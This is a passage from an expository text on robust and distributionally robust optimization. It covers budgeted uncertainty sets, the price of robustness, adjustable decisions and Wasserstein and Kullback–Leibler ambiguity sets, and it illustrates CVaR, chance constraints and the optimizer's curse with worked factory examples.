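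When a constraint has many uncertain coefficients, making it more reliable takes a relatively small increase in the budget. Suppose a plan has 400 constraints, each with 200 uncertain coefficients, and the planner wants the chance of any violation to stay below 1%. Limiting each constraint's chance of violation to a 400th of that is enough, and it raises the budget from 34 to about 58.

The saving depends heavily on the errors being independent. Suppose one badly calibrated instrument gives all 200 coefficients the same error, equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, and that each coefficient's error affects the constraint equally. A budget of 33.9 then covers the error only up to 17% of its maximum. The plan has about a 41% chance of breaking the limit, although the bound computed under independence is 1%.

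### Three experiments by Bertsimas and Sim

Their first experiment is a knapsack problem, in which the solver chooses the most valuable selection from 200 items of uncertain weight without exceeding a weight limit. The nominal solution is worth 5,592, and full protection lowers that value by 5.5%. If the planner accepts a violation probability of up to 0.57%, a budget of about 37 is enough, and the loss falls to 1.54%, almost three quarters less than with full protection. This is a favorable case for the method, with one constraint and many errors of similar size.

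The second experiment uses the 150 stocks from Delage's example. As $\Gamma$ rises, the robust portfolio spreads the money more widely, but once $\Gamma$ exceeds 41, it puts everything into a single stock.

A rough calculation explains the jump. Suppose the investor divides the money among all 150 stocks so that each can fall short by the same amount. The expected return is then 16.8%, and each deviation can reduce it by about 0.10 percentage points, so the guaranteed return is about $16.8 - 0.10\,\Gamma$ percent. The safest stock has an expected return of 15% and guarantees 12.7% for every $\Gamma \ge 1$, because a portfolio of one stock has only one error. The two guarantees are equal near $\Gamma = 40$. Above that, the single stock has the higher guarantee, so the optimal portfolio switches to it. The expected return then drops at once by almost two percentage points, while the guaranteed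 return changes smoothly.

If the errors are independent, the extra caution gains almost nothing, because the tighter bound on the probability of missing the guaranteed return is already below 0.1% at $\Gamma = 41$. An investor who raises $\Gamma$ further guards against dozens of simultaneous deviations by giving up the diversification that made them unlikely to matter.

PILOT4, the third experiment, is less favorable. Full protection worsens the objective by 7.11%, and weaker protection recovers little of that loss because each row has few uncertain coefficients. Constraint 372, one of the longer rows, has 27 uncertain coefficients and needs a budget of 13 for a 1% bound. At the nominal solution, only seven of the 27 multiply a nonzero variable, so this budget already gives full protection. One of the seven terms also accounts for about half of the possible damage, and errors can't cancel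 reliably when a few are much larger than the rest.

### Robust designs that cost little

Percentages can mislead when the plan would never achieve the nominal value. For example, the antenna with 40 rings is designed to minimize the sidelobe level, the peak of the unwanted signal outside the directions of interest. Ben-Tal and colleagues report the range of this level over 100 random draws of the errors.

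| Design | Sidelobe level without errors | With errors up to 0.1% | With errors up to 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0.018 | 97 to 536 | 2,469 to 11,552 |
| Robust, ellipsoid | 0.065 | 0.0653 to 0.0657 | 0.0657 to 0.0712 |
| Robust, box | 0.110 | 0.1095 to 0.1099 | 0.1077 to 0.1151 |

The ellipsoidal design's sidelobe level is 3.6 times the nominal one, so the price of robustness is very large by the usual definition. But the nominal level of 0.018 requires exact weights, which nobody can build into an antenna. In practice, the robust design performs more than a thousand times better than the nominal one. The difference between the two robust designs is a more useful measure of the price of robustness. The sidelobe level is about 40% lower with the ellipsoid than with the box.

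A second version of the problem minimizes the average (root-mean-square) distance from an ideal signal instead of the peak distance. The nominal design's distance is 0.014 without errors and between 2.9 and 19.6 with errors of up to 2%. A robust design for those errors stays at about 0.025 with or without them.

The truss, a framework of thin bars, has a low price of robustness even by the usual definition. Its designer distributes a fixed total weight of material among possible bars to minimize compliance, a measure of how much the structure gives under a load. Ben-Tal and colleagues scale the nominal design's compliance under the intended load to 1.000. A stray load only 1% as large, in a bad direction, produces a compliance 17 times higher, because the optimizer placed no material to resist forces in directions outside the intended load.

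The robust design keeps the 12 joints that the nominal design used, but it must be stiff under an ellipsoid of loads that contains the intended load and every stray load up to 10% of its size. Its compliance is at most 1.003 over the whole ellipsoid, where the nominal design's exceeds 3,360. Moving a little material into the directions that the nominal design neglected removes almost all of the weakness, and it raises compliance under the intended load by only about 0.2%, to 1.002.

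### What protecting the NETLIB problems costs

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski conclude that the robust solutions to the NETLIB problems "nearly lose nothing in optimality." The 2002 survey reports that protection against errors of 0.1% never worsened the objective value by more than 1%.

Roos and den Hertog (2018), in *Reducing conservatism in Robust Optimization*, attribute a less encouraging result to the same study. With errors of up to 1%, 27 of the 90 nominal solutions severely violate a constraint, and some robust solutions have objective values up to 10% worse than the nominal ones. They describe this loss as ten times the uncertainty.

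The two results are compatible. Errors ten times as large led to a maximum price ten times as large, as expected if the price grows in proportion to the size of the uncertainty set. Even at the lower error level, the maximum price was ten times the error. Whether the price of protection is negligible therefore depends on how accurate the data are. The 1% and 10% figures are both maximums, so they give little information about the typical problem.

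### Waiting for some of the data

Part of the price comes from having to commit before the data are known. Werner separates this part from the cost of bad data. Let $v(u)$ be the best value available to a planner who knows that the data are $u$, $\bar u$ the nominal data, and $R$ the best value a fixed plan can guarantee over the whole set. Then

$$v(\bar u) - R \;=\; \Big[v(\bar u) - \min_{u \in \mathcal U} v(u)\Big] + \Big[\min_{u \in \mathcal U} v(u) - R\Big].$$

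The first bracket is the loss that even a fully informed planner would suffer in the worst case. The second is the loss from committing too early, which is the only part that better timing can recover.

In the factory with separate limits of 50 and at most one wrong rate, a fixed plan can guarantee only 45.5 of the nominal 50 units. A manager who measured both rates first would cut back at most one process and produce at least $25 + 50/2.2 = 47.7$ units. The wrong rate itself therefore reduces guaranteed output by about 2.3 units, and fixing the plan before measuring the rates reduces it by about another 2.3.

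Adjustable robust optimization, which Ben-Tal and co-authors introduced in 2004, takes advantage of such opportunities. It is one of several extensions of the basic robust counterpart, a subject that Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2006), in *Selected Topics in Robust Convex Optimization*, survey. The planner fixes some decisions $x$ now and leaves others, $y(u)$, to depend on the data:

$$\max_{x,\,y(\cdot),\,t}\; t \quad \text{subject to} \quad t \le f(x, y(u)), \quad g_i(x, y(u), u) \le b_i \;\text{ for all } u \in \mathcal U \text{ and every } i.$$

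The unknown $y$ is now a function, with a value for every possible $u$, so the general problem is much harder to solve. A common simplification is to allow only affine decision rules, $y(u) = p + Qu$, and solve for $p$ and $Q$. The resulting plan is still safe for every $u$ in the set, but a more complicated rule might perform better.

For the factory, a suitable rule sets the output of process $j$ to $25 - 2.5\,\zeta_j$, where $\zeta_j$ is the measured error in its rate as a fraction of 0.2. Its emissions are then

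$$(2 + 0.2\,\zeta_j)(25 - 2.5\,\zeta_j) = 50 - 0.5\,\zeta_j^2,$$

which never exceeds 50. Since at most one rate is off, total output is at least 47.5. This simple rule recovers about nine tenths of what early commitment costs, provided that the measurements arrive before production and are accurate.

Waiting does not always improve the guarantee. Werner restates a theorem by Ben-Tal and Nemirovski which implies that the second bracket is zero in linear problems where each constraint's data vary independently of the others'. For example, with a single joint limit of 100 and the box, both rates may turn out to be 2.2, and then even a fully informed manager can produce only 45.5 units. Information still helps whenever the data turn out better than that.

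### Coupled errors and violations shared across constraints

A coupled uncertainty set, such as the ellipsoid or the budget set, reduces the performance a fixed plan gives up for robustness only when the coupled errors appear in the same constraint. In an extreme case that Roos and den Hertog point out, only the right-hand sides are uncertain, so each constraint contains a single uncertain number. A budget set that lets any one of these numbers reach its full deviation then gives the same robust counterpart as a box, so knowing that few of the limits will be wrong does not change the plan.

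Adjustable decisions can use this information, as in the factory with separate limits. Roos and den Hertog instead limit the total violation across all constraints, rather than ruling out every violation. Their plan must satisfy every constraint on the nominal data, and its expected total violation must stay below a chosen level for every distribution in an ambiguity set. In some NETLIB problems, standard protection against 1% errors worsens the objective by more than 4%, while their method worsens it by 0.1% and prevents over half of the violation. Their method also gives an answer when the robust counterpart has no feasible plan.

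That is a good trade for unmet demand, where a small shortage costs little and shortages at different sites can be added together. It suits a safety limit poorly, because the method may leave a violation in place when removing it would be expensive, and because, in the sum, a large violation of one limit counts the same as small violations of many.

### Choosing among equally good worst cases

*Pareto Efficiency in Robust Optimization* (Iancu and Trichakis, 2014) distinguishes between robust plans whose worst cases are equally good. It calls a robust solution Pareto efficient if no other feasible decision does at least as well for all data in the uncertainty set and better for some.

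Suppose a farmer can plant one of two crops. The first always earns 1 per acre, and the second earns between 1 and 1.4. Both guarantee 1 per acre, so a solver that considers only the worst case may choose either, although the second is never worse and can earn up to 40% more.

For linear objectives, solving a second problem for another scenario is a remedy if that scenario lies in the interior of the uncertainty set. If some decision dominated the result, its advantage would be a linear function of the data that is never negative on the set. That advantage must be zero at the interior scenario, because the result is optimal for the second problem, and a linear function that is zero at an interior point and never negative on the set is zero throughout. In the farmer's case, any scenario in which the second crop earns more than 1 is enough.

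Iancu and Trichakis tested the approach on portfolio, inventory and project-management problems and found substantial gains. The second problem is no harder to solve than the original robust one, and the worst-case guarantee stays the same. The gains come entirely in cases better than the worst one, so the approach reduces how much performance robustness sacrifices in ordinary cases.

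## Sets of probability distributions instead of sets of parameters

An uncertainty set does not distinguish likely members from unlikely ones. The factory's box plan guards against rates of 2.2 in both processes, whether such days come every week or once a century. Bertsimas and Sim's bound on violations uses a little more information. It assumes that errors are symmetric and independent, and it holds for every distribution that meets those assumptions. Distributionally robust optimization starts from such a set of distributions, called the ambiguity set.

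People often know something about probabilities without knowing the distribution. Suppose the factory's emission rates vary from day to day with a standard deviation of about 0.1, and the factory has measured them on 60 days. The average of the measurements has a standard error of 0.013, so the factory knows the mean well. But a kind of day that occurs 1% of the time has a 55% chance of being missing from the record, so the factory knows very little about rare bad days.

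Let $u$ be the uncertain data, here the two rates on a given day, and let $\ell(x,u)$ be the loss from plan $x$, here the day's emissions. If $\mathcal P$ is the ambiguity set, the worst-case expectation of the loss is

$$\sup_{P \in \mathcal P}\; \mathbb E_P[\ell(x,u)],$$

where "sup" means the maximum, or the value that the expectations approach if none of them reaches it. The planner can minimize this quantity or require it to stay below a limit.

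The result is ordinary stochastic programming if $\mathcal P$ contains a single distribution, and ordinary robust optimization if it contains every distribution on an uncertainty set $\mathcal U$. In the second case, the worst-case expected loss equals the largest loss in $\mathcal U$, because no average of losses can exceed the largest one and a distribution that puts all its probability on the worst member attains it. Ambiguity sets between these extremes give worst-case expectations between the two.

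Optimizing against a set of distributions can be easier than optimizing against a single known one. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, point out that computing an expectation under a known continuous distribution is intractable in high dimensions even for very simple losses, while many worst-case expectations over a set of distributions reduce to convex programs. One reason is that the worst distribution is often concentrated on a few points, so a short sum replaces a high-dimensional integral.

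### Moment sets

A moment set contains all distributions whose mean, variance or other averages have given values or lie in given ranges. The distributions can otherwise have any shape, and the worst-case ones tend to have strange shapes.

Suppose a factory's daily emissions under a plan average 90 and are never negative. By Markov's inequality, they reach 100 on at most 90% of days. The bound is exact, because the factory might emit 100 on 90% of days and nothing on the others. If the factory also knows that the standard deviation is 5, the share of days at 100 or above is at most 20%, and the worst distribution puts 20% of days at 100 and 80% at 87.5. Under a normal distribution with the same mean and variance, the share would be 2.3%.

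The 20% comes from a duality argument. The parabola

$$q(z) = \left(\frac{z - 87.5}{12.5}\right)^2$$

is never negative, and it is at least 1 whenever $z \ge 100$. It therefore lies on or above the function that equals 1 on days at or above the limit and 0 on all other days, so the probability of such a day is at most $\mathbb E[q(z)]$. That expectation is the same for every distribution with the given mean and variance, namely $(5^2 + 2.5^2)/12.5^2 = 0.2$. In general, the probability of being at least $k$ standard deviations above the mean is at most $1/(1+k^2)$.

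For any other loss, the dual problem is likewise to find the quadratic function with the lowest expectation among those that lie on or above the loss for every $u$. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* shows that, under mild conditions, this expectation equals the worst-case expectation. The dual is itself a robust optimization problem because its constraint must hold for every $u$. If the loss is the largest of finitely many linear functions and $u$ can take any value, the dual becomes a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem that standard solvers handle. Adding third or higher moments generally makes the problem NP-hard.

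The mean and variance are themselves estimates. In 2010, Delage and Ye proposed a set of distributions whose mean lies in an ellipsoid around the sample mean and whose spread exceeds the sample's by at most a stated factor. With more data, the planner can shrink both the ellipsoid and the factor. The set still contains many implausible distributions, because very different distributions can have the same mean and variance.

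### Divergence balls

Another way to build an ambiguity set is to start with a reference distribution $\hat P$, usually the one that gives each recorded day the same probability, and include every distribution close to it. For outcomes with reference probabilities $\hat p_i$, a divergence measures closeness by

$$D_\phi(P,\hat P) = \sum_i \hat p_i\, \phi\!\left(\frac{p_i}{\hat p_i}\right),$$

where $\phi$ is a convex function with $\phi(1)=0$. The choice $\phi(s) = s\log s - s + 1$ gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or relative entropy. With $\phi(s) = \tfrac12|s-1|$, the result is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event.

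A Kullback–Leibler ball around recorded data contains only reweighted versions of the record, so an outcome that never occurred keeps a probability of zero. Within a ball of radius $r$, the worst-case expectation is

$$\inf_{\lambda > 0}\; \lambda r + \lambda \log \mathbb E_{\hat P}\big[e^{\ell(x,u)/\lambda}\big],$$

and the worst distribution multiplies each outcome's probability by a factor proportional to $e^{\ell(x,u)/\lambda}$, with $\lambda$ at its optimal value. Suppose emissions were 95 on nine recorded days and 105 on the tenth. With a radius of 0.1, the probability of a bad day can rise from 10% to about 26%, and the average from 96 to 97.6. For a fixed reference distribution and a loss that is convex in $x$, the planner's problem is convex.

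The worst case under total variation is more abrupt. It moves a share $r$ of the probability from the best outcomes to the worst outcome that the set allows. Reversing the two arguments of the Kullback–Leibler divergence gives a different ball, whose distributions can give probability to outcomes missing from the record. This ball has its own statistical optimality property.

### Wasserstein balls

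A divergence compares probabilities outcome by outcome and ignores how far apart the outcomes are. Suppose the record shows a rate of exactly 2 every day. A distribution with a rate of 2.01 every day is then infinitely far away in Kullback–Leibler divergence, and so is one with a rate of 50.

The Wasserstein distance takes the size of the change into account. Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, describe it as the lowest cost of turning one pile of dirt into another. A transport plan $\pi$ states how much probability moves from each point $\hat u$ to each point $u$, and the type-1 distance is the smallest average distance over all plans that turn $\hat P$ into $P$:

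$$W_1(P,\hat P) = \inf_{\pi}\; \mathbb E_\pi\big[\|u - \hat u\|\big].$$

A Wasserstein ball of radius 0.1 around a constant rate of 2 includes a distribution with a rate of 2.1 every day and one with a rate of 3 on 10% of days and 2 on the rest. Unlike a Kullback–Leibler ball, a Wasserstein ball contains continuous distributions even when the reference distribution consists of a few recorded points.

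The simplest result about these balls concerns losses that can't change too fast. Suppose the loss has Lipschitz constant $L$, meaning that moving the data by a distance $d$ changes the loss by at most $Ld$. For any transport plan from $\hat P$ to $P$,

$$\mathbb E_P[\ell] - \mathbb E_{\hat P}[\ell] \;=\; \mathbb E_\pi\big[\ell(u) - \ell(\hat u)\big] \;\le\; L\,\mathbb E_\pi\big[\|u-\hat u\|\big].$$

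The left-hand side does not depend on the plan, so the bound also holds for the cheapest one, whose average distance is at most $r$ for any $P$ in the ball. If $\hat P$ gives $N$ recorded points $\hat u_i$ equal weight, it follows that

$$\sup_{W_1(P,\hat P)\le r} \mathbb E_P[\ell(x,u)] \;\le\; \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \ell(x,\hat u_i) + rL.$$

The two sides are equal for a linear loss on an unbounded space if $L$ is its smallest Lipschitz constant, because shifting every recorded point by $r$ in the steepest direction raises the average loss by exactly $rL$. Equality also holds for other convex losses, although reaching it may require a sequence of distributions that move smaller and smaller shares of probability farther and farther. The bound can be too high if the loss levels off or the data have physical limits, because moving the points may then raise the loss by less than $L$ per unit of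 distance.

For the factory, the loss is $u_1x_1 + u_2x_2$. With the Euclidean norm, its Lipschitz constant is the length of the plan, $\sqrt{x_1^2+x_2^2}$. If the recorded rates average 2 and the radius is 0.1, average emissions stay within the limit for every distribution in the ball exactly when

$$2(x_1+x_2) + 0.1\sqrt{x_1^2+x_2^2} \le 100.$$

The best plan again splits production evenly. Each process produces 24.15 units, for a total output of 48.3 and a margin of 3.4.

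This is also the robust counterpart for a circle of radius 0.1 around the mean rates, because the ball lets the mean move by up to 0.1 in any direction. The region's shape depends on the norm. If the distance were the larger of the two changes instead of the Euclidean distance, the region would be a square and total output would be 47.6. The robust counterpart guarantees that emissions stay within the limit on every day with rates in the circle, whereas the Wasserstein constraint guarantees this only for the average over days.

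Losses that are not linear require the dual, in which $\lambda$ acts as a price per unit of transport:

$$\inf_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \lambda r + \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \sup_u\big[\ell(x,u) - \lambda\|u-\hat u_i\|\big].$$

For a linear loss, a penalty below $L$ per unit of distance makes the inner maximum infinite, because the loss can grow faster than the penalty as a point moves. At a penalty of exactly $L$, moving a point gains nothing, and the formula gives the sample average plus $rL$. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn show that the dual becomes a finite convex program if the loss is the largest of finitely many concave functions of $u$. For piecewise linear losses and suitable norms, it is often a linear program. They also give a convex program whose solution describes a worst-case distribution, or a sequence of distributions that approaches the worst case if no single distribution attains it. A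 planner can inspect this distribution to see which outcomes the plan protects against.

### Rare large violations behind an acceptable average

The plan with an output of 48.3 keeps average emissions at or below 100 for every distribution in the ball. One of these distributions leaves both rates at 2 on 99% of days and raises them to 9.07 on the remaining 1%. The factory then emits 96.6 on ordinary days and 438 on bad ones, for an average of exactly 100.

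A limit on the average allows this because low emissions on some days compensate for high emissions on others. Such a limit may be reasonable for a pollutant whose harm depends only on the yearly total, but it is poorly suited to a bridge or a reactor, because unused margin on one day does not make up for a failure on another.

A common alternative is the probability requirement from stochastic programming, known as a chance constraint:

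$$\Pr\nolimits_P\big(\ell(x,u) \le b\big) \ge 1 - \varepsilon.$$

The distributionally robust version requires this for every $P$ in the ambiguity set. It limits how often violations occur but not how large they are. With $\varepsilon = 5\%$, a plan that exceeds the limit on 4% of days passes whether it exceeds it by 1 unit or by 1,000.

Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, takes size into account. For a continuous distribution, it is the average loss over the worst share $\varepsilon$ of outcomes. The general definition is

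$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(\ell) = \inf_\tau\; \tau + \frac1\varepsilon\,\mathbb E_P\big[\max\{\ell(x,u) - \tau,\, 0\}\big].$$

The best $\tau$ is the value-at-risk, the smallest level that the loss exceeds with probability at most $\varepsilon$. CVaR is never below the value-at-risk, so if CVaR is at most $b$, the chance constraint holds too. CVaR is also convex in the plan whenever the loss is, while an ordinary chance constraint is often nonconvex.

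CVaR is itself a worst-case expectation, equal to the highest average loss over all distributions that make no outcome more than $1/\varepsilon$ times as likely as $P$ does. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* describes this as one case of a general correspondence between worst-case expectations and coherent risk measures, a class of rules for scoring uncertain losses.

A catastrophe much rarer than $\varepsilon$ can still have little effect on CVaR. A violation on one day in 10,000 has a weight of only 0.2% in the average over the worst 5% of days. As $\varepsilon$ approaches zero, CVaR approaches the largest possible loss under the distribution, and the planner is again protecting against the worst case.

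### Which tail constraints a solver can handle

Computing the worst-case CVaR over an ambiguity set is often no harder than computing the worst-case expectation. CVaR is defined as a minimum over $\tau$ of an expression containing an expectation. If that minimum can be swapped with the worst case over $P$, the planner can take the worst-case expectation and let the solver choose $\tau$ along with the plan. The survey proves that this swap is valid for CVaR and several related risk measures. Whether a robust chance constraint is tractable depends much more on the ambiguity set.

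With a moment set, a linear constraint remains easy. Let $m(x)$ and $s(x)$ be the mean and standard deviation of the left-hand side, and suppose nothing else is known about the distribution. The bound $1/(1+k^2)$ then turns the robust chance constraint into

$$m(x) + \sqrt{\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}}\; s(x) \le b.$$

This is a second-order cone constraint of the same form as the ellipsoidal one, with a safety margin of 4.36 standard deviations for $\varepsilon = 5\%$ and 9.95 for $\varepsilon = 1\%$. Under a normal distribution, 1.64 and 2.33 would be enough.

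CVaR leads to the same constraint. If the worst share $\varepsilon$ of days averages $t$ above the mean, the other days must average $t\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$ below it, and the variance is at least $t^2\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$. So $t$ is at most $\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon}$ standard deviations, and the earlier two-point distribution attains this bound.

For a divergence ball, a robust chance constraint is equivalent to an ordinary one under the reference distribution with a smaller $\varepsilon$. Only the total probability of a violation matters, and multiplying the probabilities of all violating outcomes by the same factor raises it with the least divergence. With a Kullback–Leibler radius of 0.05, an $\varepsilon$ of 5% becomes 0.81%. The robust constraint is therefore as hard to solve as the ordinary one. It is easy if the constraint is linear and the reference distribution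 is normal, but with recorded data it becomes a combinatorial problem, because the solver must choose which recorded days may break the limit.

With a type-1 Wasserstein ball, the worst distribution similarly moves the recorded days closest to the limit just past it, until the transport budget runs out. For a linear loss, the robust chance constraint holds if moving a share $\varepsilon$ of the days past the limit would use at least the whole budget. Moving days that already break the limit uses none of the budget, which makes the condition non-convex.

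A safe and tractable substitute is to require

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(\ell) + \frac{r\,\|x\|_2}{\varepsilon} \le b,$$

with CVaR computed from the record and the Euclidean norm as the distance. This is the exact worst-case CVaR constraint for a linear loss on an unbounded space. It also coincides with the robust chance constraint if no recorded day breaks the limit.

The table compares these constraints for the factory, assuming uncorrelated rates with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The reference distribution is normal, and $\varepsilon$ is 5%. Each entry is the largest total output that satisfies the constraint for every distribution in the set.

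| Ambiguity set | Average emissions at most 100 | At most 5% of days above 100 | Worst 5% of days average at most 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution only | 50.0 | 47.3 | 46.6 |
| Kullback–Leibler ball, $r=0.05$ | 49.4 | 46.1 | 45.3 |
| All distributions with this mean and variance | 50.0 | 43.3 | 43.3 |
| Type-1 Wasserstein ball, $r=0.01$ | 49.8 | 43.7 | 43.7 |
| Type-1 Wasserstein ball, $r=0.1$ | 48.3 | 28.1 | 28.1 |

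The radii are illustrative, so the table does not rank the families, but it shows that the loss of output depends strongly on what the planner limits. A Wasserstein radius of 0.1 lowers output by less than 2 units when the constraint concerns the average, but by about 19 when it concerns the tail. The difference comes from the factor $1/\varepsilon$, because a radius that allows all days to move by 0.1 also allows 5% of them to move by 2.

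A type-2 ball limits such rare, distant moves more tightly, because it weights the probability moved by the square of the distance. With the same radius, 5% of days can move by at most 0.45, and the CVaR constraint allows an output of 40.6.

If engineers know that neither rate can physically exceed 2.2, the planner can also exclude every distribution that gives higher rates any probability. All of these constraints would then allow at least 45.5 units, because the box plan never breaks the limit at rates up to 2.2.

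### Leaving out implausible distributions

Knowing the structure of the data, such as its bounds, can shrink an ambiguity set. In *Structured Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Chaouach, Oomen and Boskos (2023) use independence between parts of the data. They build a separate Wasserstein ball for each part, and their ambiguity set contains every joint distribution formed by taking one distribution from each ball and treating the parts as independent. As data accumulate, this set shrinks faster than a single ball with the same coverage, provided that each part has few dimensions.

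In the factory, a single ball contains distributions in which both rates are far too high on the same 5% of days. If the rates are independent and each is that high 5% of the time, both are high on only 0.25% of days. This difference matters for constraints on the tail but not for a limit on average emissions, because the average of a sum depends only on each rate's own distribution.

A set that contains only distributions with independent parts is generally not convex, so Chaouach and colleagues can derive a dual only for some losses. They therefore also propose a convex set that places a separate transport limit on each part without requiring exact independence. The statistical guarantees for both sets assume that the parts are independent. If they are not, either set may leave out the true distribution.

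A single ball has one transport budget for the whole range of outcomes, so a distribution can use all of it in the region where the plan is most vulnerable, even if the data give no reason to expect such a concentrated error. In *Local-Discrepancy Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Papagoudis and Boskos (2026) call a distribution highly irrelevant if it is very unlikely to have produced the data but could strongly affect the expected loss. To exclude many of these distributions, they divide the outcomes into regions and give each region its own budget for moving probability out of its points.

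Suppose the factory has recorded 100 days. Under the current plan, the rates on 10 hot days would have to move by 0.05 to break the limit, and the rates on 90 cool days by 0.2. With a type-1 ball of radius 0.01, moving all the hot days past the limit uses half the budget. The other half can move cool days amounting to 2.5% of all days, so the worst-case share of violations is 12.5%. If the planner instead divides the budget in proportion to the number of days, the hot days get 0.001 and the cool days 0.009. Then hot days past the limit can make up at most 2% of all days and cool days at most 4.5%, for a total of 6.5%.

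The dual has a separate multiplier $\lambda_k$ for each region in place of the single $\lambda$, and Papagoudis and Boskos derive tractable versions for some classes of losses. Local budgets don't help when a unit of transport raises the expected loss equally everywhere. For example, the worst-case average of a linear loss on an unbounded space depends only on the sum of the type-1 budgets.

In simulations, the local sets can lead to better decisions than Wasserstein balls with the same coverage. Papagoudis and Boskos calibrate that coverage numerically on a chosen class of distributions and leave finite-sample guarantees for later work. The missing guarantees are a significant gap for a safety constraint, because a budget that is too small near the limit removes protection where the plan needs it.

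## Out-of-sample disappointment and the optimality of distributionally robust decisions

A plan that an optimizer picked using data needs more protection than a plan fixed in advance, because the optimizer tends to pick plans whose costs the data understate. Suppose ten plans have the same true cost, and each plan's estimated cost has an independent normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The optimizer picks the plan with the lowest estimate, which is on average 1.54 below the true cost, even though each estimate is correct on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. It grows slowly with the number of plans. With thirty, the average error is about twice the standard deviation (Muehlhauser, 2011, *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*).

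### Why choosing makes predictions optimistic

If someone fixes a plan before seeing the data, an unbiased estimate of its cost has an expected error of zero, a point that Ben-Haim (2020) includes in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. The bias comes from the choice. Let $c(x)$ be the true cost of plan $x$, $\hat c(x)$ an unbiased estimate of it, and $\hat x$ the plan with the lowest estimate. Then

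$$\mathbb E\big[\min_x \hat c(x)\big] \;\le\; \min_x \mathbb E[\hat c(x)] \;=\; \min_x c(x) \;\le\; \mathbb E[c(\hat x)].$$

The first step holds because the lowest estimate is never above the estimate for any particular plan. The last step holds because no plan can cost less than the best one. So, on average, the predicted cost of the chosen plan is too low or, at best, right.

The bias shrinks when one option is clearly better than the others, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. In their example, three options have unit-variance errors, and the expected disappointment is 0.85 if all three are equally good. The 2006 article put it at 0.22 if the true values are one standard deviation apart. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) attributes that figure to a simulation error and revises it to 0.54, even though the best option is chosen 73% of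 the time. If the true values are three standard deviations apart, the expected disappointment is 0.07.

The curse also affects constraints. Suppose ten plans for the factory all emit 101 units a day on average, one more than the limit, and the estimates again have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each plan has a 16% chance of appearing legal. There is an 82% chance that at least one does, and if one does, an optimizer searching for a legal plan will find it.

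Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy. If the plans' true costs and the estimation errors are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the planner should move each estimate halfway toward the mean true cost. The adjusted estimate is the expected true cost given the data, so it remains correct on average whichever plan the optimizer picks. This works if the planner knows the distribution of true costs before seeing the data. Distributionally robust optimization doesn't require that knowledge, but its estimates are somewhat pessimistic.

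### Predictors, prescriptors and disappointment

*From Data to Decisions* (Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2017) formulates the question of how much pessimism is enough as an optimization problem over all possible ways of using the data.

They assume that the uncertain data $u$ can take $d$ values, such as $d$ kinds of day at the factory. The record consists of $N$ independent draws from an unknown distribution $P$, and $\hat P_N$ gives each value a probability equal to its share of the record. The true expected cost of plan $x$ is $c(x,P) = \mathbb E_P[\ell(x,u)]$.

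A predictor $\hat c(x,\hat P_N)$ turns the record into a predicted expected cost for every plan. The corresponding prescriptor $\hat x(\hat P_N)$ picks a plan with the lowest predicted cost. The out-of-sample disappointment is the probability that the true expected cost of this plan exceeds the prediction:

$$\Pr\big(c(\hat x, P) > \hat c(\hat x, \hat P_N)\big).$$

For a plan fixed in advance, the definition is the same with $x$ in place of $\hat x$. Disappointment counts only the predictions that are too low, regardless of how far off they are, whereas the squared error that statisticians often use to judge an estimate treats errors in both directions alike.

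The most obvious predictor, the average cost over the record, performs badly by this measure. For a fixed plan with a variable cost, the central limit theorem implies that the sample average is too low about half the time, however long the record. Choosing the plan with the lowest average makes this worse. With the ten equally good plans, the lowest estimate is too low unless all ten are too high, so the disappointment is $1 - 2^{-10}$, or 99.9%.

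A predictor that always gives the largest possible loss never disappoints, but it is useless. Van Parys and colleagues therefore look for the least conservative predictor whose disappointment still falls fast enough as data accumulate. They require that for every plan $x$ and every distribution $P$,

$$\limsup_{N\to\infty}\; \frac1N \log \Pr\big(c(x,P) > \hat c(x,\hat P_N)\big) \;\le\; -r,$$

which means roughly that the disappointment must fall at least as fast as $e^{-rN}$. The planner chooses $r$. The requirement covers every $P$ because nobody knows which one is true.

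One predictor is less conservative than another if it gives a lower or equal cost for every plan and every possible record. Many pairs of predictors can't be ranked this way, since each may be lower for some records, so there is no obvious reason for a best one to exist. Van Parys and colleagues prove that for any $r > 0$ there is one, and that it is a worst-case expectation:

$$\hat c_r(x,\hat P_N) = \max_P\Big\{\mathbb E_P[\ell(x,u)] \;:\; \sum_{i=1}^d \hat p_i \log\frac{\hat p_i}{p_i} \le r\Big\}.$$

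The sum is the relative entropy $D(\hat P_N\,\|\,P)$, with the recorded distribution as its first argument. The competing predictors can be any continuous functions of the plan and the record. The ambiguity set appears only in the solution, and its radius is the required decay rate.

### The large-deviations argument

The proof depends on how likely a misleading record is. Take any particular sequence of $N$ days in which kind $i$ makes up a share $p'_i$. Under $P$, this sequence has probability $\exp(N\sum_i p'_i\log p_i)$. At most $\exp(-N\sum_i p'_i\log p'_i)$ sequences have these shares, so a record with shares $P'$ has a probability of at most $e^{-N D(P'\|P)}$. There are no more than $(N+1)^d$ possible sets of shares. Adding them up gives a version of Sanov's theorem: for any set $\mathcal D$ of possible records,

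$$\Pr(\hat P_N \in \mathcal D) \;\le\; (N+1)^d \exp\Big(-N \inf_{P'\in\mathcal D} D(P'\,\|\,P)\Big).$$

It follows that $\hat c_r$ meets the requirement. If the true $P$ is in the ball around the record, the worst case over the ball is at least $c(x,P)$, so there is no disappointment. Disappointment can therefore occur only when $D(\hat P_N\|P) > r$, and the records for which this holds have a total probability of at most $(N+1)^d e^{-rN}$.

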